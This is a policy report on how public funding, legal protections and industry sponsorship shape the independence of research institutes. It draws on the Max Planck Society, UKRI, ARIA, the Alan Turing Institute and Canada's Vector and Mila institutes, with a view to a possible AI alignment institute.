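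Thomas Sattelberger, a former state secretary at the federal research ministry, told DW that the society needs public supervisory bodies that are liable for misconduct. The president and the members of the governing bodies are now liable to the society only for intent and gross negligence. Stricter liability might make supervisors more attentive, but also more wary of unusual research. If ministers appointed them, the reform would address the Court's objection but weaken the independence that the association was meant to protect.

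A new institute could separate the two jobs without adding ministers. The Fraunhofer Society, which runs institutes for applied research, is also a registered association, but its president doesn't chair its Senate. An alignment institute could go further by letting its managers attend the supervisory body's meetings without a vote, filling most of the seats with outside scientists, and excluding anyone who holds a post at an AI company or has a financial stake in one.

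## Securing long-term state funding

Ministers have few votes in the Max Planck Society, but their governments provide most of its money. According to its annual accounts, the society received a core grant of 2,187.9 million euros in 2025 and another 344 million in project grants. Its own capital, all from private sources, was 515 million euros. Even if the society could sell all the assets behind this capital, including land, the proceeds would replace the core grant for less than three months. Its independence therefore depends heavily on how reliably the federal government and the 16 states pay.

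### How the federal government came to share the cost

The West German states funded the society in its first years. In 1949 they signed an agreement at Königstein to fund research institutes jointly. According to the Niedersächsisches Innenministerium's *Königsteiner Schlüssel*, that agreement is the origin of the formula the states still use to divide their part of the society's grant. The formula weights a state's tax revenue at two-thirds and its population at one-third, so rich and large states pay more.

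The Max Planck Society had little money to distribute in its early years. Balcar (2024), in *Die MPG in ihrer Zeit*, describes it as hardly more than its predecessor under a new name, occupied with gathering up institutes scattered across West Germany. This changed from 1955, when the Paris Treaties restored most of West Germany's sovereignty.

The federal government began to contribute in the 1950s and agreed in 1964 to pay half. In 1969 parliament added Article 91b to the Basic Law. The article lets the federal and state governments agree to fund research together but doesn't require them to. The present agreement, from 2007, set up the Joint Science Conference (Gemeinsame Wissenschaftskonferenz, GWK), where the science and finance ministers of all 17 governments meet.

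### From the parliaments to a department

The federal government has 16 votes in the conference, which it must cast as a block, and each state has one. A decision needs 29 of the 32 votes, so the federal government and at least 13 states must support it. Each year the governments negotiate the grant with the society and the conference decides on it, but the Bundestag and the state parliaments must still provide the money in their budgets.

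The grant covers nearly all the institutes together. Two of them are legally separate, one as a limited company and the other as a foundation, but they apply jointly with the society. The Executive Committee then divides the money in the society's budget, including the resources that new directors have agreed with the president. Departments do not have to apply to a ministry for this money, and no government sets their budgets.

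The federal government and the states have agreed to split the funding 50:50, except at the Institute for Plasma Physics, where the federal government pays 90 per cent. In practice the federal government has also been paying more than half of the funding for the other institutes. The table combines the society's accounts with figures from the federal research ministry (BMFTR) in *Gemeinsame Forschungsförderung durch Bund und Länder (institutionelle Förderung)*. The later figures include the plasma physics institute, which joined the society's grant in 2021, so the two pairs of years aren't strictly comparable.

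| Year | Federal government (million euros) | States (million euros) | Total (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 980.8 | 784.0 | 1,764.7 |
| 2020 | 1,033.7 | 784.0 | 1,817.7 |
| 2024 | 1,220.1 | 907.0 | 2,127.1 |
| 2025 | 1,234.2 | 953.8 | 2,187.9 |

### What many payers prevent, and what one can hold up

The average state paid about 60 million euros in 2025, less than 3 per cent of the core grant. A state government that disliked an institute's findings couldn't use the grant to punish that institute alone, because the society decides how to divide the money. The government would have to withhold money from the whole society, including any institutes in its own state, or persuade other governments to join it. This protects an institute much better against a state than against the federal government, which pays more than half of the grant, a share the states could hardly replace.

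The same rules give a reluctant government several ways to delay or block an increase. *Änderung des GWK-Abkommens* (2026), from Bremen's Senatorin für Umwelt, Klima und Wissenschaft, describes the rules and proposals to change them. Any four states, or the federal government alone, can block a decision. Joint funding also needs the vote of the state where the institution is based. If a decision isn't unanimous, any single government then has four weeks to demand that the heads of government take it up.

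Governments that are willing to pay more can't easily make up the difference either, because paying the society more than their agreed share requires the consent of the federal government and every state. If both sides keep strictly to the 50:50 split, the society also loses a federal euro for each euro the states refuse to pay.

Between 2016 and 2020 the federal government got round this by paying the whole annual increase itself, so the states' figure in the table is the same for 2019 and 2020. By 2020 the federal government was paying about 125 million euros more than half of the total. Since 2024 the governments have been shifting this excess back to the states in seven equal yearly steps, and outside plasma physics it had fallen to about 87 million euros in 2025. That year the states' payments rose by 5.2 per cent and the federal government's by 1.2 per cent.

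The states' contributions will keep rising faster than the grant. If the grant outside plasma physics grows by 3 per cent a year until 2030, the states will have to pay about 27 per cent more in 2030 than in 2025, an increase of nearly 5 per cent a year. The federal government will have to pay about 7 per cent more over the same period.

GWK's *Aktualisierung von Verwaltungsvereinbarungen* (2026) lists changes that the conference's committee drew up in May 2026. A host state that voted against joint funding would still protect its own budget but could no longer stop the others from paying. Extra payments to the society would need support from only the federal government and a simple majority of the states. Sending a decision to the heads of government would require four governments instead of one. In exceptional cases, other governments could temporarily cover a state's missing share. Bremen's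 government authorised its ministers to agree, and the conference was due to discuss the proposals on 10 July 2026.

### The Pact for Research and Innovation

The yearly increase comes from the Pact for Research and Innovation, which the governments first agreed in 2005 and have renewed several times. It covers the Max Planck Society, three other large research organisations (Fraunhofer, Helmholtz and Leibniz) and the DFG. The fourth Pact runs from 2021 to 2030 and provides for grants to rise by 3 per cent a year. An announcement carried by idw, a German science news service, described the conditions the Pact creates as binding.

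In Bund und Länder's *Pakt für Forschung und Innovation IV in den Jahren 2021-2030* (2024), the governments only "strive" for 3 per cent, subject to yearly budget talks with the institutions and to the money parliaments provide. The GWK attached the same two reservations to the Pact for 2011 to 2015, so they aren't a sign of new doubts.

In return, each organisation signs a target agreement with measures towards five aims:

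- taking up new and risky research
- passing on knowledge to business and society
- working more closely with universities, companies and each other
- recruiting and keeping the best people, with target quotas for women
- maintaining research infrastructure and sharing data

The organisations report regularly to the GWK, using indicators. Every year the governments judge progress against the organisations' own targets and international benchmarks. The GWK also planned a review for 2025 and put revised target agreements for the second half of the Pact on that year's programme.

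These aims leave the choice of topics to the scientists, and the Pact's general text sets no automatic funding cut for missing a target. The reporting is therefore a fairly mild form of control. It is also a weak test of whether the money is well spent, because the governments are judging a programme they designed and paid for. GWK's *Pakt für Forschung und Innovation* (2021) calls the third Pact a success. The aims could cause problems for an alignment institute, since closer work with companies would count as progress even if those companies owned the AI systems it was studying.

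The Pact sets no growth rate for the years after 2030, so its growth target covers only the first four years of a directorship that begins in 2026 and may last twenty. From 2030, the Pact provides only that the governments will fully keep to their agreed shares. A policy paper carried by idw calls for growth of at least 3 per cent a year beyond 2030 and says that rising costs have already reduced science budgets in real terms. In a ten-point plan addressed to a new federal government, the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft has also asked for reliable funding.

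### What inflation did to the 3 per cent

The society's core grant rose by 2.9 per cent, from 2,127.1 million euros in 2024 to 2,187.9 million in 2025. This was slightly below the 3 per cent budget growth that the society reports in its accounts. German consumer prices rose by about 2.2 per cent in 2025, so the grant grew by roughly 0.6 per cent in real terms.

The two years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine were very different. According to the Federal Statistical Office, consumer prices rose by 6.9 per cent in 2022 and 5.9 per cent in 2023. Suppose the society received exactly the promised 3 per cent in both years:

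- A grant of 100 euros in 2021 grew to 100 × 1.03 × 1.03 = 106.1 euros in 2023.
- Goods that cost 100 euros in 2021 cost 100 × 1.069 × 1.059 = 113.2 euros in 2023.
- The 2023 grant therefore bought 106.1 ÷ 113.2 = 93.7 per cent of what the 2021 grant had bought.

This is a real loss of 6.3 per cent over two years, even with the governments keeping their promise in full. To offset it, a grant the size of 2024's would have had to be about 143 million euros larger. At 2025's rate of real growth, the society would need roughly ten years to return to its 2021 level.

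Consumer prices are only a rough guide to the Max Planck Society's costs. Its staff cost 1,466 million euros in 2025, or two-thirds as much as the core grant, so the true loss depends mostly on pay settlements. Energy and water cost another 122 million. Still, the example shows that a fixed percentage increase protects an institute better against a hostile budget vote than against rising prices. The founders of a new institute could ask for increases tied to an index of research wages and prices, though finance ministries would probably resist taking on that risk.

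### The Academic Freedom Act and its reform

A secure grant is less useful if the ministry controls every item of spending. Under ordinary German budget rules, an institution normally loses any money it hasn't spent by the end of the year, and it can't freely move money between budget headings. The Academic Freedom Act (Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetz) of 2012 relaxed these rules for the Max Planck Society and other named institutions. They can carry money over, move it between running costs and investment, and create posts without a binding staffing plan. They may also pay scientists more than the usual public-sector rates if the extra comes from non-public sources.

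At the end of 2025 the society had 245 million euros in carry-over funds, or about 11 per cent of a year's core grant, up from 197 million a year earlier. Carry-over lets a director save for expensive equipment, such as a computing cluster, and avoids a rush to spend in December. But a finance ministry looking for savings could take a large balance as evidence that the society doesn't need its next increase.

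The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, approved a reform of the Act on 16 October 2026, as dpa-AFX reported in *Forschungseinrichtungen dürfen Top-Forscher besser bezahlen* (2026). Publicly funded institutes may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees, and the reform relaxes this rule for non-profit institutes that rely on project grants. Petra Olschowski, Baden-Württemberg's research minister, said that 150 institutes would benefit. The federal government expected fewer applications for individual exemptions, according to the Bundestag's *Novellierung des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetzes* (2026).

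The higher pay still can't come from German public money, directly or indirectly. During the bill's passage, the governing parties amended it to allow the use of EU funds where EU rules permit, as Haufe explains in *Forschungsausschuss billigt Reform des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetzes* (2026). They also increased from 11 to 15 the number of named institutions exempt from the pay rule. The new ones include centres for astrophysics and for the transformation of chemistry.

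The Left party voted against the bill in committee. It objected that the reform mainly helps top earners and does nothing for scientists below that level. It also criticised the removal of a clause that would have required the research ministry to agree on controls with the finance ministry. The Greens supported the bill, but the committee rejected their demand for a review by March 2028 of its effects on bureaucracy.

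The reform changes little for the Max Planck Society, which already had the exemption. It matters more for a new alignment institute that starts on project grants and has to compete with AI companies for staff. Such an institute could offer higher salaries but would have to fund them with EU money or private donations, and the most interested donors may be the same AI companies.

### What a parliament could end in one budget

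The society's funding depends partly on law and partly on established practice, and the parts that matter most from year to year are the easiest to end.

| Protection | What it rests on | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of research | Article 5(3) of the Basic Law | A constitutional amendment, with two-thirds majorities in the Bundestag and Bundesrat |
| Joint funding and the 50:50 split | Agreements between the governments | Two years' notice to the end of a calendar year |
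| Carry-over and other budget freedoms for federal money | The Academic Freedom Act | An ordinary federal law, which parliament could pass alongside a budget |
| The size of the grant | The yearly federal and state budgets | A lower figure in one budget |
| Growth of 3 per cent | The Pact, with its reservations | A lower figure in one budget |

A parliament could therefore stop the growth or cut the grant without repealing anything. The notice period protects the method of sharing the cost but doesn't guarantee an amount.

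The governments have nevertheless paid reliably. The conference took its funding decisions for 2025 on 22 November 2024 (GWK, 2024), about two weeks after the federal coalition broke up. The Bundestag didn't pass the 2025 budget until the following September, but the society still reported its 3 per cent increase. A deep cut would also be awkward for the governments, because staff contracts and pensions continue. The society lists 903 million euros in claims on its funders for obligations that the current year's money doesn't cover. The governments therefore have a reason to keep paying for existing commitments, but they could still cut new departments, equipment and fixed-term posts.

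One weakness of the agreements is that they don't make clear whether a state that gives notice only leaves or ends the agreement for everyone. If the main agreement lapses, so does the one for the Max Planck Society. Under the 2026 proposals, the other states would carry on after one left. The notice period for the main agreement would rise to three years, and that agreement would continue automatically as long as at least ten states remained. The governments would also discuss whether a state that left should lose some federal equalisation money, which would be a real threat to the nine states that received 327 million euros of this kind in 2025.

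The Leibniz Association, which brings together 96 research institutions, has a safeguard that a single new institute could copy. If the federal government or the host state stops funding a Leibniz institute, the institute receives three more years of money to wind down. The same guarantee would give researchers at an alignment institute time to finish and publish their work, though it wouldn't save the institute from a hostile government.

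## Keeping ministers out of research decisions

In Britain, much of the public money for research goes through a single agency, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and the usual safeguard against ministerial interference is the Haldane principle. Its legal protection is much narrower than the common understanding of the principle, which is that the government sets the budget and researchers decide how to spend it.

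### What Haldane recommended in 1918

Richard Haldane, a former lord chancellor, chaired a committee on the machinery of government that reported in 1918. The committee recommended that each department control the research it required for its own work, but that research for general use come under a separate body. That body would answer to a minister who had no large department to run and so no administrative reason to dislike the results.

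Haldane took the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, set up during the war, as his model. According to LSE's *Lessons from the past* (2019), he recommended a similar structure for medical research, and later governments used it for other research councils. He wanted these councils to work alongside government departments' own research but be controlled differently. He did not propose that scientists decide how to spend the whole research budget.

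The historian David Edgerton, in *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy*, argues that Lord Hailsham, a Conservative minister, invented the principle in 1963 and presented it as an old tradition. In a later article, *Haldane principle's centenary is a good time to bury its myth* (2018), Edgerton notes that Harry Melville, secretary of the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, never mentioned a Haldane principle in his 1962 history of the department. This omission doesn't prove that nobody held the idea, but Melville ran the body that Haldane had taken as his model and would probably have known of it.

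The principle had no founding text, so governments could define it to suit themselves. The blog Soft Machines quotes a government that said it was committed to the principle while claiming a "legitimate role of Ministers in taking long-term and large-scale strategic investment decisions". Those decisions were about new research institutes, whose running costs would later have to come from the science budget.

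In 1971 Lord Rothschild, who headed the government's central policy staff, proposed a different rule for applied research. A department, as the customer, would specify and pay for the work, and a research council or laboratory, as the contractor, would do it. The government accepted this in 1972 and moved part of the budgets of the agricultural, medical and environmental research councils to departments. Rothschild's rule suits work that a customer can describe in advance, such as testing an AI system before a ministry buys it. It suits alignment research less well when nobody yet knows which question to ask. A department that dislikes one result also might not commission further research.

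### What section 103 protects

The principle became law with the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, which created UKRI out of seven research councils and two other funding bodies. The original Bill didn't mention it. Soft Machines' *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle* contrasted the government's promise to strengthen the principle with a clause that let ministers give UKRI directions. The government added the principle by amendment in February 2017. The British Academy (2017), which represents the humanities and social sciences, welcomed the change because people with the right expertise would decide on individual proposals.

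Section 103 defines the principle narrowly. Naomi Weir of the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research, quotes the definition: "decisions on individual research proposals are best taken following an evaluation" of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. The definition calls for an evaluation but doesn't specify who decides. In its budget explainer, UKRI (2025) interprets the principle more broadly, to mean that researchers themselves are best placed to decide.

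The minister's duty is also weak. Under section 103, the minister must "have regard to" the principle when making a grant to UKRI, setting its conditions or giving a direction. In law, this means the minister must consider the principle but need not follow it. The minister sets the amount and terms of UKRI's grant, and UKRI must comply with directions under section 102.

| Decision | Who takes it | Protection from ministers |
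|---|---|---|
| The total budget | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | None in the Act |
| Its division between fields | UKRI, within the conditions and priorities that ministers set | Ministers must consider UKRI's advice and the balance between research council funding and block grants to universities |
| The choice of single proposals | UKRI's councils, after expert review | Ministers must have regard to the Haldane principle |

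The Act has a firmer rule for Research England, the part of UKRI that gives universities block grants. Any condition a minister attaches to this money must apply to every institution or to every institution of a specified kind. This makes it hard to use the grant against one university whose research has annoyed the government.

### ARIA's stronger protection

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created in 2022 to fund risky research, is better protected from ministers than UKRI. Its programme directors are scientists and engineers who each design a programme and choose its projects. Their freedom resembles a Max Planck director's, but their fixed terms last only a few years, and most of the work takes place in other organisations' laboratories.

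Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, a minister may give ARIA directions only if the minister considers them "necessary or expedient" for national security. The minister appointed the first chief executive, but Schedule 1 of the Act leaves later executive appointments to ARIA's chair, whom the minister appoints. The minister can refuse consent to the chair's choices only on the same national security grounds.

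ARIA also has some protection against early closure. Section 8 of the Act lets ministers dissolve the agency by regulations, but not within ten years of the Act's passing. The Act received Royal Assent on 24 February 2022, according to its *Explanatory Notes* (2022). Ministers would therefore need a new Act of Parliament to abolish ARIA before late February 2032. That gives programme directors time to try ideas that may fail, which the Act expressly allows.

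None of this guarantees ARIA any money. The minister "may" make grants to it and may attach conditions, including repayment. ARIA and its sponsoring department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), have also agreed to work within a separate *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which carries no legal powers. The exception for national security would matter more to an alignment institute than to most laboratories, because ministers increasingly treat AI as a security question, as they did with the Alan Turing Institute in 2025.

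### The minister's letter to the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for AI and data science. It is a charity with its own trustees, so a minister can't simply give it orders. It opened in 2015 as a centre for data science and added AI in 2017. Its work included health and the environment as well as security. In 2024 it received a five-year public grant of £100 million.

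In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Douglas Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that Kyle wanted defence and security at the core of the institute's work and suggested new leadership to match its "renewed purpose". Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quoted his demand that its other activities "be reoriented". Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* reported that future funding would depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty* noted that Kyle still described the institute as an independent body.

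The institute gave way within weeks. On 15 August Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, published a reply agreeing to "step up" its work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities. Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports that employees had accused Kyle of threatening to withdraw the money. Times Higher Education also reported that Innes announced her departure on 4 September. The institute later closed, completed or spun out 78 projects.

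Meanwhile a whistleblower complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. JawaPos' *Institut AI Unggulan Inggris Didesak Reformasi Strategis Usai Dinilai Kurang Efektif* (2026), an Indonesian newspaper's summary of Guardian reporting, says the Commission reminded the trustees of their legal duties. AcademicJobs' *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review*, a weaker source because it comes from a recruitment site, says the case ended in March 2026 with formal advice and continued monitoring. The Commission supervises trustees, not ministers. Charity law requires trustees to use their own judgment about the charity's purposes, but it doesn't stop a funder from setting terms, and if trustees refuse those terms, the charity may lose most of its income.

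Kyle did have grounds to criticise the institute's performance. In April 2026 UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* found clear scientific excellence but judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The panel recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core", closer engagement with stakeholders, including board seats for them, and the return of external scientific advice. The last recommendation suggests that the institute had lacked the kind of outside scientific scrutiny that a Max Planck institute receives.

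UKRI called the review independent, but UKRI also funds the institute and answers to the same government. The panel reported nine months after Kyle's letter, when the institute had already turned towards defence. The panel's findings therefore support better management much more strongly than they support Kyle's choice of mission, because a badly run institute could have improved its governance and kept its work on health.

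Gurr left in early April 2026 to become the permanent chair of the competition regulator. The new chief executive, George Williamson, had worked on national security in government. UKRI asked for a plan by September and an independent assessment of it. On 30 November 2026 Times Higher Education reported that a review had found "positive progress" on value for money. By then Kyle had got most of what he asked for, including the new leadership, without having to choose or reject any research proposals.

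### UKRI's new budget

The dispute over UKRI was about how to divide money between fields. In October 2025 DSIT allocated UKRI £38.6 billion for the four years from April 2026. That December UKRI announced that it would divide its money between four "buckets". It stopped confirming overall settlements for its research councils (Times Higher Education, *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*, 2025). The figures below come from UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, and the changes are calculated from them.

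| Bucket | 2026–27 (£ million) | 2029–30 (£ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 3,638 | −0.4% |
| Government and societal priorities | 1,924 | 2,176 | +13.1% |
| Support for innovative companies | 1,638 | 1,945 | +18.7% |
| Skills, infrastructure and other shared needs | 2,004 | 2,227 | +11.1% |
| Total | 9,220 | 9,986 | +8.3% |

Within the bucket for government priorities, spending on AI rises from £143 million to £397 million a year. Part of the small fall in curiosity-driven research is relabelling, because UKRI is moving some university funding into other buckets. Even so, almost all the growth is outside curiosity-driven research.

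Ministers and UKRI insisted that they were protecting curiosity-driven research. A diagram from UKRI (2026) puts the share for such research at 50.6 per cent for 2026–27, but leaves out the fourth bucket. Including it lowers the share to 39.6 per cent, falling to 36.4 per cent by 2029–30. CaSE objects in *‘High-level mapping’ and past comparisons* that a large part of the money is block funding for universities. Universities can spend this freely, so ministers do not control it. But grants for topics that researchers propose themselves come to £815 million, or less than 9 per cent of UKRI's budget.

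The science minister, Patrick Vallance, replied that this kind of grant would grow from £737 million in 2025–26 to £866 million in 2029–30, according to Times Higher Education's *Anxiety ‘understandable’ but science money ‘is there’*. That would be a 17.5 per cent rise, although UKRI warns against direct comparisons with budgets from before the change.

Researchers were angriest about physics funding. In early 2026 several councils paused grant schemes, and the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which funds particle physics and astronomy, had to save £162 million by 2029–30. It asked project leaders to model cuts of up to 60 per cent. UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, told MPs that nobody had cut the council's budget. He blamed electricity prices, exchange rates and too many new projects, as Times Higher Education's *UKRI chief blames leaks as cuts ‘not well communicated’*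 reported.

According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Chair to Minister for Science, Innovation, Research and Nuclear* (2026), the Commons science committee wanted to know whether the cuts resulted from bad governance or a deliberate choice. In Beyond the Vote's summary of their letter, Vallance and Chapman answered that they had not weighed the money for AI and quantum technology against particle physics. That may well be true of the procedure, but money promised to AI still wasn't available for anything else.

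The final cuts to physics were milder than researchers had feared. In July 2026 the STFC announced that the science budget for particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics would fall by 2.7 per cent over four years, and that current grants would run to their end. In October the Public Accounts Committee criticised UKRI for realising too late that the STFC's plans were unaffordable (ITPro, *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms*). The cuts are therefore better evidence of poor planning than of political interference.

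The evidence that ministers influenced the wider budget is stronger. In February, Chapman wrote to researchers of "clear direction from government" to "focus and do fewer things better", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *More ‘tough decisions’ on science spending to come*. DSIT had also announced that it would manage research money in a "more agile way". According to Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade*, this would let it withdraw support from work that wasn't delivering the expected results. An elected government is entitled to have priorities for public money, but this approach could end research that needs ten years to succeed because it looks like a failure after three.

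Experts continued to review proposals throughout. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Chapman described five objectives DSIT had set for UKRI. He also raised the possibility of commissioning more research through programmes with a tighter scope. Reviewers in such programmes can still choose the best proposal, but someone else sets the question that the proposals must answer. Lord Stern, an economist on the committee, worried that officials further down would interpret the government's list of priorities too rigidly. Chapman agreed that this was a danger and trusted leadership and culture to prevent it.

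### Institutes that submit no proposals

Section 103 protects individual proposals, so it would do very little for a director-centred institute, which has few of them. A minister could comply with the section and still cut the whole field's budget, give the institute a new purpose or make the next grant depend on a change of director.

For alignment research, a change of purpose may be the most likely of these. Suppose an institute finds that a system the government has just bought misleads its users. A minister who wanted no more such findings could ask the institute to concentrate on defending the country against foreign AI, a respectable aim that might even come with more money. The institute would be freer to refuse than the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, but only if it could survive without the grant.

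Research England's rule against singling out institutions wouldn't protect a national alignment institute, since it would probably be the only one of its kind. The institute's founding law would have to restrict the conditions ministers can attach to its core grant, and could bar any about topics, staff or publication. The law could also require ministers to publish any instruction they give on national security grounds, unless an independent judge agreed to keep it secret. ARIA's ten-year protection against dissolution would be worth copying too, but with a guaranteed minimum grant for the same period.

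## Taking money from industry sponsors

An institute that also has income from companies can better withstand a minister's threat to cut its grant, but it has to protect its research from the companies. Canada's national AI institutes have depended on both government and company money since 2017.

### How Canada set up its institutes

Canada's federal government announced the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy in its 2017 budget. The government's *Grants and Contributions*, a public register of payments, lists attracting and keeping academic talent as one of the strategy's purposes. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, leads the strategy with three institutes: Amii in Alberta, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

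The strategy also pays for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which fund a chosen researcher's work for five years at a time. According to the Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26*, 41 of its 57 faculty members hold one. The chairs are the closest thing in the Canadian system to a Max Planck directorship, but they have fixed terms and don't come with an institute.

Mila is the older of the two institutes considered here. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded it at the Université de Montréal in 1993, and it took its present form in 2017 as a partnership with McGill University, according to QueerTech's job-board profile, *Mila*.

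Vector was a new institute, which *The Vector Institute at five* (Balakrishnan, 2022) describes as built around Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Toronto's researchers were losing their best graduates to American companies. In July 2016 one of the researchers, Brendan Frey, told a gathering of bankers and insurers that a former doctoral student of his was earning a million dollars a year at Google. Ed Clark, a retired head of TD Bank, then called the chief executives of some of Canada's largest companies and told them they had to sponsor an institute. When Vector opened in March 2017, governments and companies had committed 135 million Canadian dollars over five years.

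The sponsors wanted something in return from the start. They couldn't match Google's salaries, so they would share access to researchers paid partly with public money. Clark told Balakrishnan that appeals to the national interest only go so far before a company asks, "What do I get out of it?" The governments had commercial aims too. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2017) reported that Ontario's premier told researchers, officials and companies at the launch that "we can own this space".

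### Who pays

The table uses the Vector Institute's *2024-25 Financials*, its latest published accounts, which cover the year to March 2025. All amounts are in Canadian dollars.

| Source of Vector's income | 2023–24 (million) | 2024–25 (million) | Share in 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 14.4 | 14.1 | 38% |
| Ontario | 6.5 | 8.1 | 22% |
| Companies | 9.9 | 9.1 | 25% |
| Investments and other | 4.5 | 5.5 | 15% |
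| Total | 35.3 | 36.9 | 100% |

No single company seems able to threaten Vector by leaving. The Vector Institute's *Ontario strengthens its AI Ecosystem leadership position* (2022) reports that 24 sponsors promised about 40 million dollars over five years. That averages about 330,000 dollars a year each, or less than 1 per cent of Vector's income, although the largest sponsors presumably pay more. In March 2025 Vector had 46.7 million dollars in cash and short-term investments, about five times what companies paid it that year. This gives it some room to refuse a sponsor's requests, but the reserve won't last if Vector keeps running deficits like that year's 5.9 million.

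The sponsors could do more damage together than separately, because the 24 agreements all run to 2027 and Vector has to renegotiate a large part of its income from companies at the same time.

Mila is larger, with 57.2 million dollars of income in 2024–25. A chart in Mila's *2024-25 Impact Report* shows two large shares, 62.5 and 22.5 per cent, which are presumably government grants and industry contracts. If so, companies paid about 12.9 million dollars. A federal registration from July 2025, published in IJF's *Mila*, a page from a Canadian investigative journalism group, breaks down 21.2 million dollars of public money:

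- 7.9 million from CIFAR
- 5.9 million from the federal industry department
- 7.2 million from the Québec government
- about 0.2 million from the National Research Council and the city of Montreal

That is well below 62.5 per cent of Mila's income, perhaps because the registration covers a different period or leaves out some grants. Québec has announced another 36 million dollars for Mila (BetaKit, *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila’s AI research*).

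Vector's directors are unpaid, and the institute says they come from business, the public sector, universities and research. Its annual report lists 11 of them but not their employers, so readers can't easily tell who has ties to a sponsor. Clark still chairs the board, and his former bank is one of the largest sponsors. Pierre Boivin chairs Mila's board.

### What sponsors receive

Vector ranks its sponsors by how much they commit. In 2025–26 it had 9 at platinum level, 18 at gold, 2 at silver and 19 at bronze. The platinum sponsors were five banks, the grocery company Loblaw, the information company Thomson Reuters, Google and the chip maker NVIDIA. The bronze sponsors included Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models. The annual report does not list the price or benefits of each level.

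Vector's sponsors can send staff to training courses, recruit at career fairs and join research projects, 17 of which ran in 2025–26. In the year to March 2022, they also had 32 private meetings with Vector's researchers to get advice on specific problems. According to the Vector Institute, sponsors get no rights to anything it invents. Mila's *Partnerships* lists similar benefits: joint projects with professors, recruitment, shared workspace and training. When the engineering software company Maya HTT became a partner, Mila (2026) promised it "privileged access" to the institute's talent pool.

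Sponsorship is therefore closer to a subscription than to a research grant. Vector says the money supports its programmes for industry and related work. In 2024–25 it spent 15.5 million dollars on helping companies, start-ups and hospitals use AI, and 12.6 million on research operations and academic partnerships.

### How sponsors can influence research without giving orders

None of these benefits lets a company choose a professor's topic or stop a paper. But a modern sponsor can influence an institute through its people, as Koppel did with Haber.

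Some researchers work for a company as well as a university. Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto from 2013, and Balakrishnan explains that this arrangement helped lay the groundwork for Vector's model. Another founder, Raquel Urtasun, persuaded Uber to put her laboratory in Toronto, next to the institute. Sanja Fidler, a Vector co-founder and faculty member, is also NVIDIA's vice president of AI research. People who also work for a company have a reason to avoid research that would embarrass it, even if nobody asks them to. But without the company job they might have left the university altogether, which Vector's founders had good reason to fear.

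Students have a weaker version of the same conflict, because many of them hope to work for a sponsor. Vector placed 96 interns in 2025–26 and ran a job board that 79 companies used. More than 100 Mila students did internships in industry in one year. A doctoral student who finds a serious fault in a company's model may hesitate to publish it just before applying there. This may be the hardest kind of influence to detect, because its effect is that some papers are never written.

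Many experiments on modern AI are impossible without enough computing power, and an institute that borrows a sponsor's machines can lose them when the agreement ends. Canada has reduced this risk by paying for public machines. Vector's new cluster, Killarney, belongs to a federal programme and tripled the computing capacity available to Vector's researchers in a year. Government of Canada records also show a contribution, running to 2028–29, for a cluster at Mila. But public machines don't give alignment researchers access to the companies' own models.

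Sponsors can also affect which questions get attention. The Vector Institute's *Vector Sponsorship from NVIDIA Renewed Through 2027* (2021) describes joint projects, one of which applies machine learning to the energy use of data centres. The topic is useful, and NVIDIA sells chips for data centres. The researchers may well have chosen it freely, but the time they spent on it wasn't available for questions without a sponsor.

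### How strong the evidence is

The best figure on how closely the institutes work with companies comes from an older page on which Mila reported, as a success, that industry partners had co-authored a third of the more than 2,000 articles its researchers had published since 2018. This shows that companies were involved in a large part of the research, but not that they changed any results. Finding that out would require comparing papers with and without company authors on the same question, and looking for projects that researchers dropped.

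The sharpest public criticism is that large companies profit from Vector's research. Jim Hinton, an intellectual property lawyer who isn't related to Geoffrey Hinton, analysed patent filings by Vector's researchers since 2017. He told Balakrishnan that Vector was "essentially a Canadian-funded skunkworks", or development laboratory, for Google, NVIDIA, Uber and other large companies. Vector replied that sponsors get no rights to its inventions, that it had never had sponsorship agreements with many of the companies he named, and that its agreement with Uber had ended. The reply doesn't cover inventions that Vector's researchers make in their company jobs, which could explain some of the filings.

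Sponsorship doesn't prevent all unwelcome findings. Vector's engineers built a test called HumaniBench and found biases in nearly all the leading AI models they examined. They also compared 11 models from around the world and released the code. Vector published this work while Google, which makes such models, was a platinum sponsor. But a fault that nearly every model shares doesn't put any one company at a disadvantage. It would be harder for Vector to publish a finding that one sponsor's product was dangerous and its rivals' were not.

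### The institutes' defence

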